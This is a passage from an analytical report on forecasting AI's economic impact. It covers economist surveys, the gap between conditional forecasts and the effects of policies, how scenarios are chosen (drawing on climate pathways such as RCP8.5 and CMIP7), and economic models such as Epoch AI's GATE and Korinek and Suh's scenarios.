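About 95% of the variance lies within scenarios. Most of this reflects the economists' own uncertainty, but they also disagree with each other, far more about how AI will affect growth than about how fast AI will progress. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 40% of the total variance, compared with 0.2% for disagreement about how likely each scenario is.

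*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) had compared published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion. The forecasts varied widely. For example, Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, while a team that included Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek expected 2.8. Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly agree about how quickly firms adopt AI and how well it can replace human services, and that their numbers differ because they expect AI to have different capabilities.

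Both could be right about the people they studied. Someone who publishes a forecast of explosive growth is usually thinking of AI that improves far beyond human ability, while a sceptic is usually thinking of something closer to a better search engine. The survey asked everyone to consider the same three scenarios, which removes much of that difference. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI progress.

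The researchers also accept that some of the disagreement within scenarios may really be about AI. Each scenario covers software, research, creative work and robots, so two people who accept "rapid progress" may imagine different systems. One may picture AI that barely passes the threshold, and another may picture AI far beyond it. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robots.

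The problem is probably worse for 2050. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and do not specify what happens over the next twenty years, so any disagreement about progress after 2030 counts as disagreement within a scenario. One economist wrote that AI capabilities would be much the same by 2050 whichever scenario occurred in 2030. The 2030 results are therefore better evidence against Cunningham than the 2050 results.

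The calculation also understates how much the scenarios matter. The researchers asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast, so they had to merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario, which hides the difference between 2.0% and 2.6% growth. Restoring that difference, using medians in place of means, would raise the variance between scenarios from about 5% of the total to between 8% and 9%, which is still small.

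The other feature is that the law of total variance counts the joint effect of the scenario and the remaining unknowns as variance within scenarios. In the unemployment example, an economist who learned only the labour-market share would be left with an average variance of 4.78, the same as one who learned only the pace of automation. The share within scenarios is still 58%, because the labour market matters most when automation is fast and that joint effect is counted there. Something similar happens in the survey, where the economists' spread of growth forecasts for 2025–2029 is about 45% wider under rapid progress than under the merged slow and moderate scenario. This is unlikely to overturn a result as lopsided as 16.1% against 0.3%, but it is a reason not to read the 95% as the share of the problem that belongs to economics.

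### New weights for late 2026

Karger and colleagues finished collecting answers in February 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since. In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems, which is no longer true in mathematics. The speed of this result looks more like the rapid scenario, though a run with so many agents may not meet the survey's cost condition. AI systems also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is at least the level of the slow scenario.

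Other evidence puts current systems well short of the rapid scenario. In November, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. A proof about fluid flow is also no evidence of whether a robot can fix a sink. But the survey asks about the end of 2030, leaving four more years for progress, and 38.6% now looks much too high for the slow scenario.

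Anyone who agrees can change the bottom row of the scenario table and keep the economists' conditional forecasts. With weights of 10% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 40% for rapid, chosen only for illustration, expected growth in 2025–2029 becomes

0.1 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.4 × 3.3 ≈ 2.8%.

Nearly tripling the weight on rapid progress adds only 0.3 points, because these economists expect so little extra growth from it. A reader who finds 2.8% far too low for such a world disagrees with them about the economic effects of rapid progress. Changing the weights can't resolve that disagreement, since even a weight of 1 on rapid progress gives only 3.3%.

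A similar reweighting had already begun by February, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts and economists, asked a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, against 10% in the main survey (the 14% above is the average). The forecast of growth under rapid progress barely differed, at 3.0% against 3.3%. The panel has different members, so some of the shift in the odds may reflect the change in respondents rather than new information.

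Changing the scenarios' weights is enough only if the news is about the input alone. If AI reaches the rapid scenario's level in 2027, firms will have three years to use it before 2030, and growth could be higher than if it arrives in December 2030. The economists' growth forecast of 3.3% covers both cases. Evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI, or whether displaced workers find new jobs, would also change the conditional forecasts, whatever model of the economy the forecaster had in mind.

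### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of an action

A table of conditional forecasts can badly mislead the officials who will want to use it to choose policies, because governments don't adopt policies at random.

In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 equally likely futures have rapid AI progress. Without a compute tax, growth is 4% in those 20 and 2% in the other 80. A government that sees AI transforming the economy is more likely to tax the computing power behind it, so the tax passes in 60% of the rapid futures and only 5% of the others. It lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points wherever it passes.

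| | Futures with the tax | Futures without the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 12, with 3.8% growth | 8, with 4% growth |
| Slower progress | 4, with 1.8% growth | 76, with 2% growth |
| Average growth | 3.3% | 2.2% |

A forecaster should expect growth of 3.3% after hearing that the tax has passed and 2.2% after hearing that it has failed. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but an official who concludes from them that the tax adds 1.1 points to growth has the effect backwards. The tax is a sign of rapid progress, which happens in 12 of the 16 futures with the tax and causes the higher growth.

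To find the effect of the tax, the official has to compare imposing it in all 100 futures with imposing it in none. Average growth is 0.2 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.2% with the tax and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4% without it, so the tax lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points. The forecaster weights each scenario by its probability given that the tax has passed, P(x | tax), but the official should use P(x), its probability before anyone knew about the tax. Statisticians call the forecaster's calculation conditioning and the official's intervening.

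The same confusion can affect question clusters and conditional trees. A forecaster might think extinction more likely after hearing that governments had restricted computing power, because governments would probably do that only after a serious scare. The question could then be a good warning sign, but it would not help governments decide whether to restrict computing power.

Even comparing two AI scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 under rapid progress. They base this on economists' forecasts that labor force participation would fall from 62% to 55.0% in the rapid scenario and to 59.2% in the slow one. The 4.2-point gap, applied to about 270 million adults, is roughly 11 million people, which they round down. They warn that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways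 too. For instance, a long war might both slow AI research and change how many people work.

For policies, Karger and colleagues tried to avoid the problem through the survey's wording. They asked what growth and participation would be if the United States adopted exactly one of six policies by the end of 2026, and if it adopted none. Respondents had to ignore the political conditions that might lead to each policy. They answered once without assuming a scenario and once assuming rapid progress.

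The median economist expected retraining support to raise participation in 2030 by 0.5 points, or by 1 point under rapid progress. They expected a guaranteed government job for anyone who wanted one to raise it by 1 point, or by 2 under rapid progress. They expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by 2 points in both cases. The economists expected a compute tax to have no effect on growth or participation, so the example's estimate of 0.2 points is more pessimistic than theirs.

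Holding the odds of the scenarios fixed is right only if the policy doesn't change them. A compute tax might slow AI down. If it cut the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 15% in the example, average growth with the tax would be 2.1%, and the tax would lower growth by 0.3 percentage points in total. The survey covered this kind of effect for only one policy, a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up progress. Respondents gave new odds for the three scenarios, assuming the government went ahead with it.

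Expected effects on growth and labor force participation don't explain which policies people supported. About 72% of the economists supported retraining, but only 14% supported the job guarantee, although they expected the guarantee to raise participation more. Among the public, 57% supported the guarantee. Karger and colleagues asked about support without assuming any scenario, so the answers don't show whether the 37% of economists who backed a basic income would become a majority if AI progressed rapidly.

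## Whether inputs can be chosen without judging their likelihood

Karger and colleagues had to choose three AI scenarios before they could ask economists about them. Every exercise involves choosing scenarios, and people who want to forecast the inputs argue that this choice is already a forecast, because planners leave out the futures they don't expect. Planners who avoid probabilities answer that they can choose on other grounds.

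### Adding one scenario

In the retraining example, a government could wait, build scalable capacity or start a full programme, and minimax regret favoured scalable capacity. Suppose an official now asks for a fourth scenario, very rapid progress. In it, AI takes over most office work within two years, and a few training centres can't expand fast enough to help many people. The losses, in billions of dollars, are again invented.

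| | Loss under very rapid progress | Regret under very rapid progress | Largest regret, first three scenarios | Largest regret, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 400 | 300 | 105 | 300 |
| Build scalable capacity | 250 | 150 | 15 | 150 |
| Full programme | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The rule now picks the full programme, though nobody has said how likely very rapid progress is. It would make the same choice if everyone in the room put the chance at one in a million. The official changed the result just by adding the scenario to the list. A less extreme scenario would have had the same effect, as long as the full programme was best in it and scalable capacity did more than 40 worse.

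The choice of policy depends on where the list stops:

| Fastest scenario on the list | Largest regret: wait | Largest regret: scalable capacity | Largest regret: full programme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 40 | Wait |
| Moderate | 10 | 10 | 40 | Tie between waiting and scalable capacity |
| Rapid | 105 | 15 | 40 | Scalable capacity |
| Very rapid | 300 | 150 | 40 | Full programme |

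An official who controls the list of scenarios can therefore get any of the three policies selected without mentioning a probability. An opponent of the full programme could reply by adding a fifth scenario in which the programme did 160 worse than the best policy and scalable capacity did fairly well, and the rule's result would change back to scalable capacity.

Planners can leave out a scenario without forecasting that it won't happen, even though leaving it out of a calculation of expected loss has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. For example, if a war would be so destructive that all three policies lose 500, every policy has a regret of 0 in that scenario. The war then can't change the choice of policy, so a planner could drop it while thinking it quite likely. A planner could also drop a scenario that is nearly the same as another on the list, or one that a different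 ministry handles.

None of these reasons applies to very rapid progress, which changes the answer, resembles nothing else on the list and is part of the government's job. A planner who leaves it out presumably thinks it won't happen or is too unlikely to plan for, which is a crude forecast. The planner can't avoid forecasting by including every possibility, because somebody can always imagine faster progress or a worse outcome.

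### How a high-end case came to be "business as usual"

Climate researchers have the best-documented experience of choosing inputs this way. The 2001 dispute over scenario probabilities produced no agreed method for assigning them, so when climate modellers needed new inputs a few years later, researchers picked them by rules. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes the process. The researchers measured each scenario by its radiative forcing, the extra energy in watts per square metre (W/m²) that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate compared with pre-industrial times. The set had to cover the range in the published literature, with about 2 W/m² between neighbouring scenarios so that their climate results would look different, and contain an even number of scenarios so that none would be the obvious middle one. Of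 324 published scenarios, 37 met the criteria, and the researchers settled on four forcing levels for 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 W/m².

No rule required anyone to estimate how likely a scenario was. This is about as close as a large scientific project has come to choosing inputs without forecasting them, but it still involved some judgement of likelihood. Experts had to accept each scenario as a plausible story of the future, and the range in the literature depended on which futures earlier modellers had thought worth writing up.

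The highest of the four representative concentration pathways (RCPs) was RCP8.5. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, describe a world of 12 billion people in 2100, with slow income growth, slow technical progress and almost ten times as much coal use. The scenario included no climate policy, and its forcing was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. That doesn't mean it had a 10% chance of being exceeded, because nobody had designed the published scenarios to be equally likely (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*).

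Many researchers nevertheless came to treat RCP8.5 as the expected future. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, traces how this happened. Riahi and colleagues had called the scenario a "relatively conservative business as usual case", meaning the high end of possible futures without climate policy. It was also the only one of the four scenarios without such policy, which made it the obvious choice for climate scientists who wanted to show what would happen if governments did nothing. Hundreds of papers went on to call it "business as usual", although its creators had attached no likelihood to it. Riahi later wished the wording had been clearer. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

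The even number of scenarios was meant to stop users from picking a default. They still picked one, based on its label rather than its position, much as Keyfitz's users had picked the middle population projection.

Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, warns against judging in hindsight that RCP8.5 should never have been in the set, since many people around 2010 expected about 4°C of warming by 2100 under the policies of the time. A later defence, summarised by the research platform TABLE, found that RCP8.5 was the closest of the four scenarios to actual cumulative emissions between 2005 and 2020. This is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios hadn't yet moved far apart. Estimates of RCP8.5's likelihood also varied a lot. Hausfather's 2019 article cites a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-authored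 by the economist William Nordhaus that estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. At either figure, RCP8.5 belonged in a set meant to cover serious risks, and the mistake was in how people used it.

### What "plausible" means in the 2026 design

The next generation of climate models used a successor called SSP5-8.5, which reached a similar forcing by assuming a smaller but much richer population burning fossil fuels. Modellers have dropped it for the generation after that. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the new design in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. (CMIP is the project in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same inputs.) A full climate model takes a lot of computing to run, so the design has only seven main scenarios, named after their emissions. The highest, called High, assumes that governments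 roll back their climate policies.

The paper calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the two using the final data, which the project released in September:

| | SSP5-8.5 | High |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, billion tonnes a year | 126 | 55 |
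| Total emissions, 2024–2100, billion tonnes | about 7,600 | about 3,820 |
| Median warming by 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |

The new worst case has about half the total emissions of the old one and falls in the middle of the previous generation's range.

Van Vuuren and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the seven scenarios because, they say, doing so takes subjective judgements on which researchers don't widely agree. They do require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", but they set no numerical threshold. In a box on terminology, they explain that a scenario is implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the purposes of the exercise, and they accept that this is a subjective judgement.

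So the team uses likelihood to decide where the range ends, even though it refuses to state probabilities. Its reasons for dropping SSP5-8.5 are ones a forecaster might give, since cheap solar power and recent emissions are evidence about what will happen. In the paper, the team also ranks the scenarios loosely. It asks for a High scenario "as high as plausible" and a Very Low one as low as plausible, and it expects people to consider these two less likely than the ones in between.

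This is still much less than Schneider wanted in 2001. An official can learn from the paper that 126 billion tonnes a year is too unlikely to plan for and that 55 billion isn't, but not whether the chance of 55 billion is 2% or 20%. Users might also miss the paper's caveat that the scenarios leave out the damage climate change would do to the economy. The High scenario is therefore plausible only if severe warming doesn't slow the growth that causes it. The modellers have a good reason to leave the damage out, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate it and would otherwise count it twice.

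A cut-off of this kind also changes in jumps. According to Hausfather's 2026 article, the highest scenarios behind the three previous rounds of IPCC assessments all gave between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming by 2100 when run through the same simple climate model. The next revision lowered the highest figure by more than a degree. Evidence for a lower figure had been building for years as solar power got cheaper and coal use levelled off, and a probability distribution could have shifted gradually with it. A city that designed its flood defences around the highest scenario would have seen no change for most of that time and then a large one.

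The revision also confused people who had taken the scenario for a prediction. President Trump said a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster reply that the scenario was never likely and that progress has since made it less so. To estimate the effect of that progress, they compare today's policies with the average of the older scenarios without climate policy, which was about 3.5°C. They attribute roughly 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between RCP8.5 and the new medium scenario to progress, so most of the difference exists because RCP8.5 was an extreme case to begin with. Trump's criticism doesn't apply to the scenario itself, which wasn't a prediction, but it is partly valid for the papers that called it business as usual.

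### Why run an input that almost nobody expects?

Sarofim and colleagues rely on probabilities to defend the continued use of very high scenarios. They combined 10,000 emissions paths, which another group had built from experts' estimates of population, economic growth and emissions, with about a thousand versions of a simple climate model. They counted how many of the roughly ten million combinations exceeded the level of SSP5-8.5.

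| What has to exceed the SSP5-8.5 level | Probability |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | 0.03% |
| Forcing (8.5 W/m²) in 2100 | about 0.5% |
| Forcing (8.5 W/m²) in 2150 | about 7% |
| Forcing (8.5 W/m²) in 2300 | 20% |

The world is more likely to reach the forcing level than the emissions level because forests, soils and other natural sources may release more greenhouse gas as the world warms. It can also reach that forcing level after 2100 if emissions continue. The World Climate Research Programme likewise says in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still pass 4°C by 2100 under the new, lower High scenario, because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is.

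Whether SSP5-8.5 is "implausible" depends on the quantity and the date. Sarofim and colleagues use a cut-off of 1% probability, though they accept that others might choose differently. By that standard, the scenario's forcing is implausible in 2100 but clearly plausible in 2150. Planners choosing inputs for AI scenarios should expect the same problem. A scenario in which AI does nearly all office work may be too unlikely for 2028 but hard to exclude for 2040, so a planner who calls it implausible has to give a date. The judgement also depends on whether the scenario means that AI could do the work or that employers would let it.

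One of the uses that Sarofim and colleagues describe hardly depends on likelihood. To estimate how much damage each extra degree of warming does, researchers can run a climate model under a very hot scenario, record the crop losses or deaths as the simulated world passes 2, 3 and 4°C, and plot a curve. A hotter scenario extends the curve to higher temperatures and makes the warming easier to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. Anybody can then combine the curve with their own probabilities for each temperature.

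AI economists could run a labour market model at 90% automation to find out where wages or tax revenue start to collapse, even if none of them expected 90%. This is a fully conditional simulation, and I see no hidden forecast in it.

The other uses do depend on likelihood. Sarofim and colleagues also want high scenarios to represent the climate after 2100 and to serve as a guide to unlikely disasters. For both uses, they ask how probable the disaster must be to deserve attention.

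### The scenario planners' replies

Planners can concede that a cut-off is a judgement of likelihood and still argue that it requires far less agreement than a forecast. Officials who weight four scenarios have to agree on a probability for each, whereas a 1% cut-off only requires them to agree on whether each scenario is above it. Officials who put very rapid progress at 2%, 10% and 40% would not agree on a forecast, but they would all include the scenario. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists, the superforecasters and the public all gave the rapid scenario more than 12% on average, so few people would have objected to including it.

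This reply is persuasive for scenarios well above or below the line, but it fails near the line, and minimax regret makes the failure worse. If one official puts the chance of very rapid progress at 1.1% and a colleague puts it at 0.9%, they barely disagree, yet the first gives the scenario full influence over the decision and the second gives it none. Officials also need to justify where they draw the line. Sarofim and colleagues mention a recommended limit of one in a million a year for a large release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant, and observe that few people carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is below 10%. The right cut-off depends on how bad the outcome would be and what it costs to prepare, so officials can't set it from likelihood alone.

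Planners can rule out some scenarios without judging what is likely to happen in the future. The IAMC, a consortium of teams that build models of energy and climate policy, fails a scenario if its figures for energy use in recent years differ from the historical record by more than 20%. People planning for AI could likewise discard any scenario that gets the present wrong, such as one in which AI still rarely solves hard mathematical problems. This would remove some scenarios with slow AI progress, but a check against the past can't set an upper limit on how fast future progress could be.

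Another reply is that planners can fix the axes in advance. If the government in the retraining example had published its range of AI progress before anyone calculated a loss, no official could have added a scenario to get the full programme, or removed one to avoid it. The climate researchers did roughly this with their rules on range and spacing, and Mengesha and colleagues did it with their yes-or-no axes. Fixing the axes early protects against manipulation, but somebody still has to decide how far each axis runs. Planners could take the ends from the fastest and slowest published forecasts of AI progress, as the climate researchers took theirs from the literature, but they would then be relying on other people's forecasts instead of making their own.

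The planners' best reply is that they can choose a scenario for the weakness it exposes. In a small example from the 2026 climate design, modelling teams found that a world of rival, inward-looking countries and a world of fast, fossil-fuelled growth could lead to similarly high emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues preferred the first for the High scenario because its people would find it harder to adapt, so researchers could learn more from it about the effects of warming. The upper limit on emissions was based on likelihood, but the choice between the two worlds was not.

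In the retraining example, scalable capacity can't grow fast enough under very rapid progress. The government could improve that policy instead of switching to the full programme. Suppose it signs agreements with universities and large employers to take trainees in an emergency. This adds 2 to the loss in the first three scenarios but cuts the loss under very rapid progress from 250 to 135. The largest regret of scalable capacity falls from 150 to 35, while the full programme's stays at 40, so scalable capacity is again the best choice under the rule. Officials who think very rapid progress is absurd might still accept the change, since it adds only 2 to the loss in the other scenarios.

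If the agreements added 30 instead, the sceptics would have good reason to ask how likely very rapid progress was. For almost any policy, a determined analyst can find a scenario in which it fails, and a government can't afford to repair every weakness. Planners who choose scenarios to expose weaknesses are therefore putting off judging how likely those scenarios are, though sometimes a repair is cheap enough that they never have to.

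### A test with rival teams

Experiments could test much of this disagreement. Researchers could give ten teams the same model, policies and decision rule, and let each team choose five scenarios without seeing the others' choices. Before starting, every member would privately write down a probability for rapid AI progress. The researchers would then compare the policies the teams ended up with.

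If nearly all the teams reached the same policy, the choice of inputs would matter little for that decision, and planners could reasonably skip forecasting them. If the teams reached different policies, and those who expected fast progress mostly chose the expensive ones, the critics would be right that the selection was an implicit forecast. The policies might also differ for reasons unrelated to what the teams expected. That would be the worst result for the planners, because the advice would then depend on little more than who took part.

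The teams would have to include people who disagree about AI. Ten teams from the same few research institutes might choose similar scenarios because they read the same papers, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the policy was sound. The climate project doesn't provide this test, since its modelling teams worked from a shared description of each scenario and didn't choose policies.

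Analysts can run a simple version on paper before they recruit anyone. The four retraining scenarios can form 11 different sets of two or more. With the original losses, minimax regret picks the full programme in all seven sets that include very rapid progress. In the other four, it picks scalable capacity three times and ties it with waiting once. Teams could therefore disagree about including the other three scenarios and still mostly reach the same policy, as long as they agreed on whether to include very rapid progress. Officials who want to keep probabilities out of the exercise would still have to judge whether very rapid progress is likely enough to include.

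## How far the conditional results can be trusted

The retraining example used made-up losses. In a real exercise, a model has to supply them, and officials will still get bad advice if the model predicts the wrong outcomes from sensible inputs. Choosing the inputs instead of forecasting them doesn't prevent this error. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed far more about which outcomes follow from given inputs than about the pace of AI.

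### Epoch AI's GATE model, step by step

In March 2025 Epoch AI released a model of the world economy that it calls GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop:

1. Investment buys computing power, directly as chips or indirectly through research on better chips and algorithms.
2. More computing power lets AI systems do more of the tasks that people now do.
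3. Automation raises output.
4. Part of the extra output pays for more investment.

For the first step, GATE tracks "effective compute", which is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Better algorithms improve every chip already installed, unlike better chip designs, which help only new purchases. Rapid expansion is expensive because factories take years to build and 30% of installed chips wear out each year.

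Some of this compute goes to training. Epoch assumes that machines can already do 10% of the tasks in the economy. That share stays at 10% until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises by roughly 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase until AI can do every task. By default, full automation takes a training run of 10^36.5 operations, compared with about 5 × 10^25 for the largest run at the start of the simulation.

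The rest of the compute runs AI workers. The number of AI workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. AI workers, human workers and ordinary capital together produce output. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and investment to make the average household as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold.

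| What Epoch assumes | What GATE computes |
|---|---|
| The compute needed to automate every task | Yearly investment in AI |
| The path from 10% automation to 100% | The growth of compute and the largest training run |
| How easily one task can replace another | The share of tasks automated each year |
| The returns to research on chips and algorithms | The number of AI workers |
| A fixed list of tasks, and no productivity growth from other sources | World output and consumption |

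GATE calculates investment and the pace of automation (right-hand column), although they are among the drivers that planners most want to avoid forecasting. Other economists use the pace of automation as an input to their models, so whether a quantity is a driver or a result depends on the model's scope. Officials who use GATE still rely on a figure for investment, because the model calculates one from other assumptions.

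GATE also leaves out the slow spread of new technology through firms. This effectively sets the adoption delay to zero, so businesses in the model use AI for a task as soon as it can do the task profitably. Leaving a driver out of a model implicitly assumes a value for it, and users may not notice that assumption.

### The default run and its readers

Epoch AI tells users that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own forecasts. This report calls such outputs conditional simulations. Epoch AI considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. The launch announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions.

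In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this far too aggressive to be plausible, although both helped to build the model. Investment explains much of the growth. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who is certain that AI will eventually do all their work has good reason to invest quickly. GATE's planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, whereas Epoch estimates that actual spending on compute is about $200 billion a year when the simulation starts.

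Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain the gap. AI companies may expect to keep only a small part of the benefits, or investors may fear regulation or see something wrong with the model. Epoch built in three optional assumptions that slow growth: companies gain too little from their research to invest enough, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to another task. The first two together cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more such assumptions would just force the model to give the answer they wanted.

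The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE on their podcast soon after its release, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Both put the chance of such growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their minds. Fradkin changed the setting for how gradually automation proceeds, which he thought nobody knew anything about, and the simulated boom moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell entered the most pessimistic settings the website would accept and still got 10% growth in 2030. He thought the model should at least allow for a future without a take-off.

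Benzell's result is a bigger problem for planners than the 23%, because they can ignore one silly default. If they run the whole permitted range and find very fast growth throughout, they may conclude that fast growth is robust, even though the range includes no slow case.

GATE has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and the program that searches for the planner's best choices sometimes fails to find them. Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a strange result disappears. An analyst who ran many cases in GATE for robust decision making might mistake a failure of the program for a failure of the policy.

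Benzell and Fradkin still thought GATE was useful, mainly because it gives economists and AI researchers a common set of assumptions to argue about. The economist Ben Golub was more positive in a review for Epoch AI. He recommended publication and especially praised how the model separates hardware improvements from software improvements. His main worry was the single parameter that determines how human and AI labor combine.

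### The elasticity of substitution

That number is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often combine inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. With two inputs of equal weight, a and b, it is

Y = (½ · a^ρ + ½ · b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

(At σ = 1 this becomes √(ab).) Let a be work that AI can do and b be work that only people can do. Both start at 1, so output does too. Suppose a then rises and b doesn't.

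| Increase in a | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.048 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| Twofold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Tenfold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| A hundredfold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI's work and people's is 0.5, output can never more than double, however much work AI does, because the work left to people limits the total. Economists call this a Baumol effect. At an elasticity of 2, AI's work can largely replace people's, and output grows without limit.

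The top row is worrying because the three columns differ by less than 0.2 percentage points for a 10% increase, and most economic data record changes of a few per cent. A modeller could fit decades of such data almost equally well with any of the three elasticities, and then be wrong by a factor of more than two about the effect of a tenfold increase.

GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and users can set it anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.83. *GATE* derives the default from economy-wide estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure how well capital replaces labour, not how well one task replaces another. Suppose AI supplied unlimited work on a third of all tasks while people went on doing the rest as before. The economy's total labour input would grow to 1.9 times its original size at the default elasticity, 1.08 times at the lowest setting and 7.6 times at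 the highest. If the displaced people all moved to the remaining tasks, as GATE assumes by default, each of those totals would be 50% larger.

Benzell finds it absurd to use one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, since nobody knows, for example, how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. He advises users to choose a low value because, even if most tasks can replace one another, the few that can't will be the bottlenecks.

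### What Korinek and Suh vary

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study wages as well as output. They divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. The maximum complexity that machines can handle rises over time at a rate the modellers assume. The scenarios differ in how many tasks lie at each level of complexity.

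| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse much sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover as capital builds up |

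The 5- and 20-year figures come from a May 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so even this set of scenarios depends on a forecast for its dates.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, says that the key difference between the scenarios is the distribution of task complexity. It is hard to say whether this distribution is an input or part of the model. Nobody chooses it, and nobody can observe the hardest tasks people do and measure how much computing they would take. Yet it determines whether wages rise forever or collapse. A planner could test every plausible speed of progress using the business-as-usual distribution and never learn that machines might become able to do everything.

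### When AI does the research

Both models leave out something that many AI researchers expect, which is AI improving AI. In the basic version of Korinek and Suh's model, nothing that happens in the economy affects the speed of automation. GATE does include research on algorithms, but it treats money as the only resource that research needs. If S is the efficiency of AI software and R is the resources spent on improving it, then, ignoring physical limits,

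yearly growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · R^λ.

Here φ measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas, λ measures how much extra resources help, and θ is a constant set so that the formula matches current growth. GATE sets φ at 0.32 and λ at 0.14. Doubling the software's efficiency therefore slows further growth by about 20%, while doubling the research budget speeds it up by only 10%.

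The 0.14 is low partly because extra money drives up the price of research. For the researchers' labour, *GATE* starts from an estimate of 0.4, based on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(0.4 − 0.32), or S^0.08. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 6%, so progress speeds up without more money or chips. But if λ were 0.25 instead of 0.4, the exponent would be −0.07 and progress would slow down after each doubling. We can't tell with much confidence from one chess program's data whether progress would speed up or slow down.

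People who expect AI progress to speed up in this way call it a software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho explain that GATE cannot produce one as people usually imagine it, because software efficiency in the model could rise several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%. An official who used GATE to prepare for very rapid AI progress would therefore never see a case in which AI improved enormously while the rest of the economy stayed much the same, which may be the case governments are least prepared for.

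The AI Futures Model from Kokotajlo's group is built around this feedback, but it takes the supply of computing power from outside. The three models can be compared by what each leaves fixed:

| | Set from outside | Computed | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Compute needed for automation, returns to research | Investment, automation, output | The list of tasks, and productivity from other sources |
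| Korinek and Suh | Pace of automation, distribution of tasks | Capital, output, wages | The list of tasks and, in the basic version, general productivity |
| AI Futures Model | Growth of computing power and of human research staff | Speed of AI research, dates of milestones | The path of computing power, however much AI enriches the economy |

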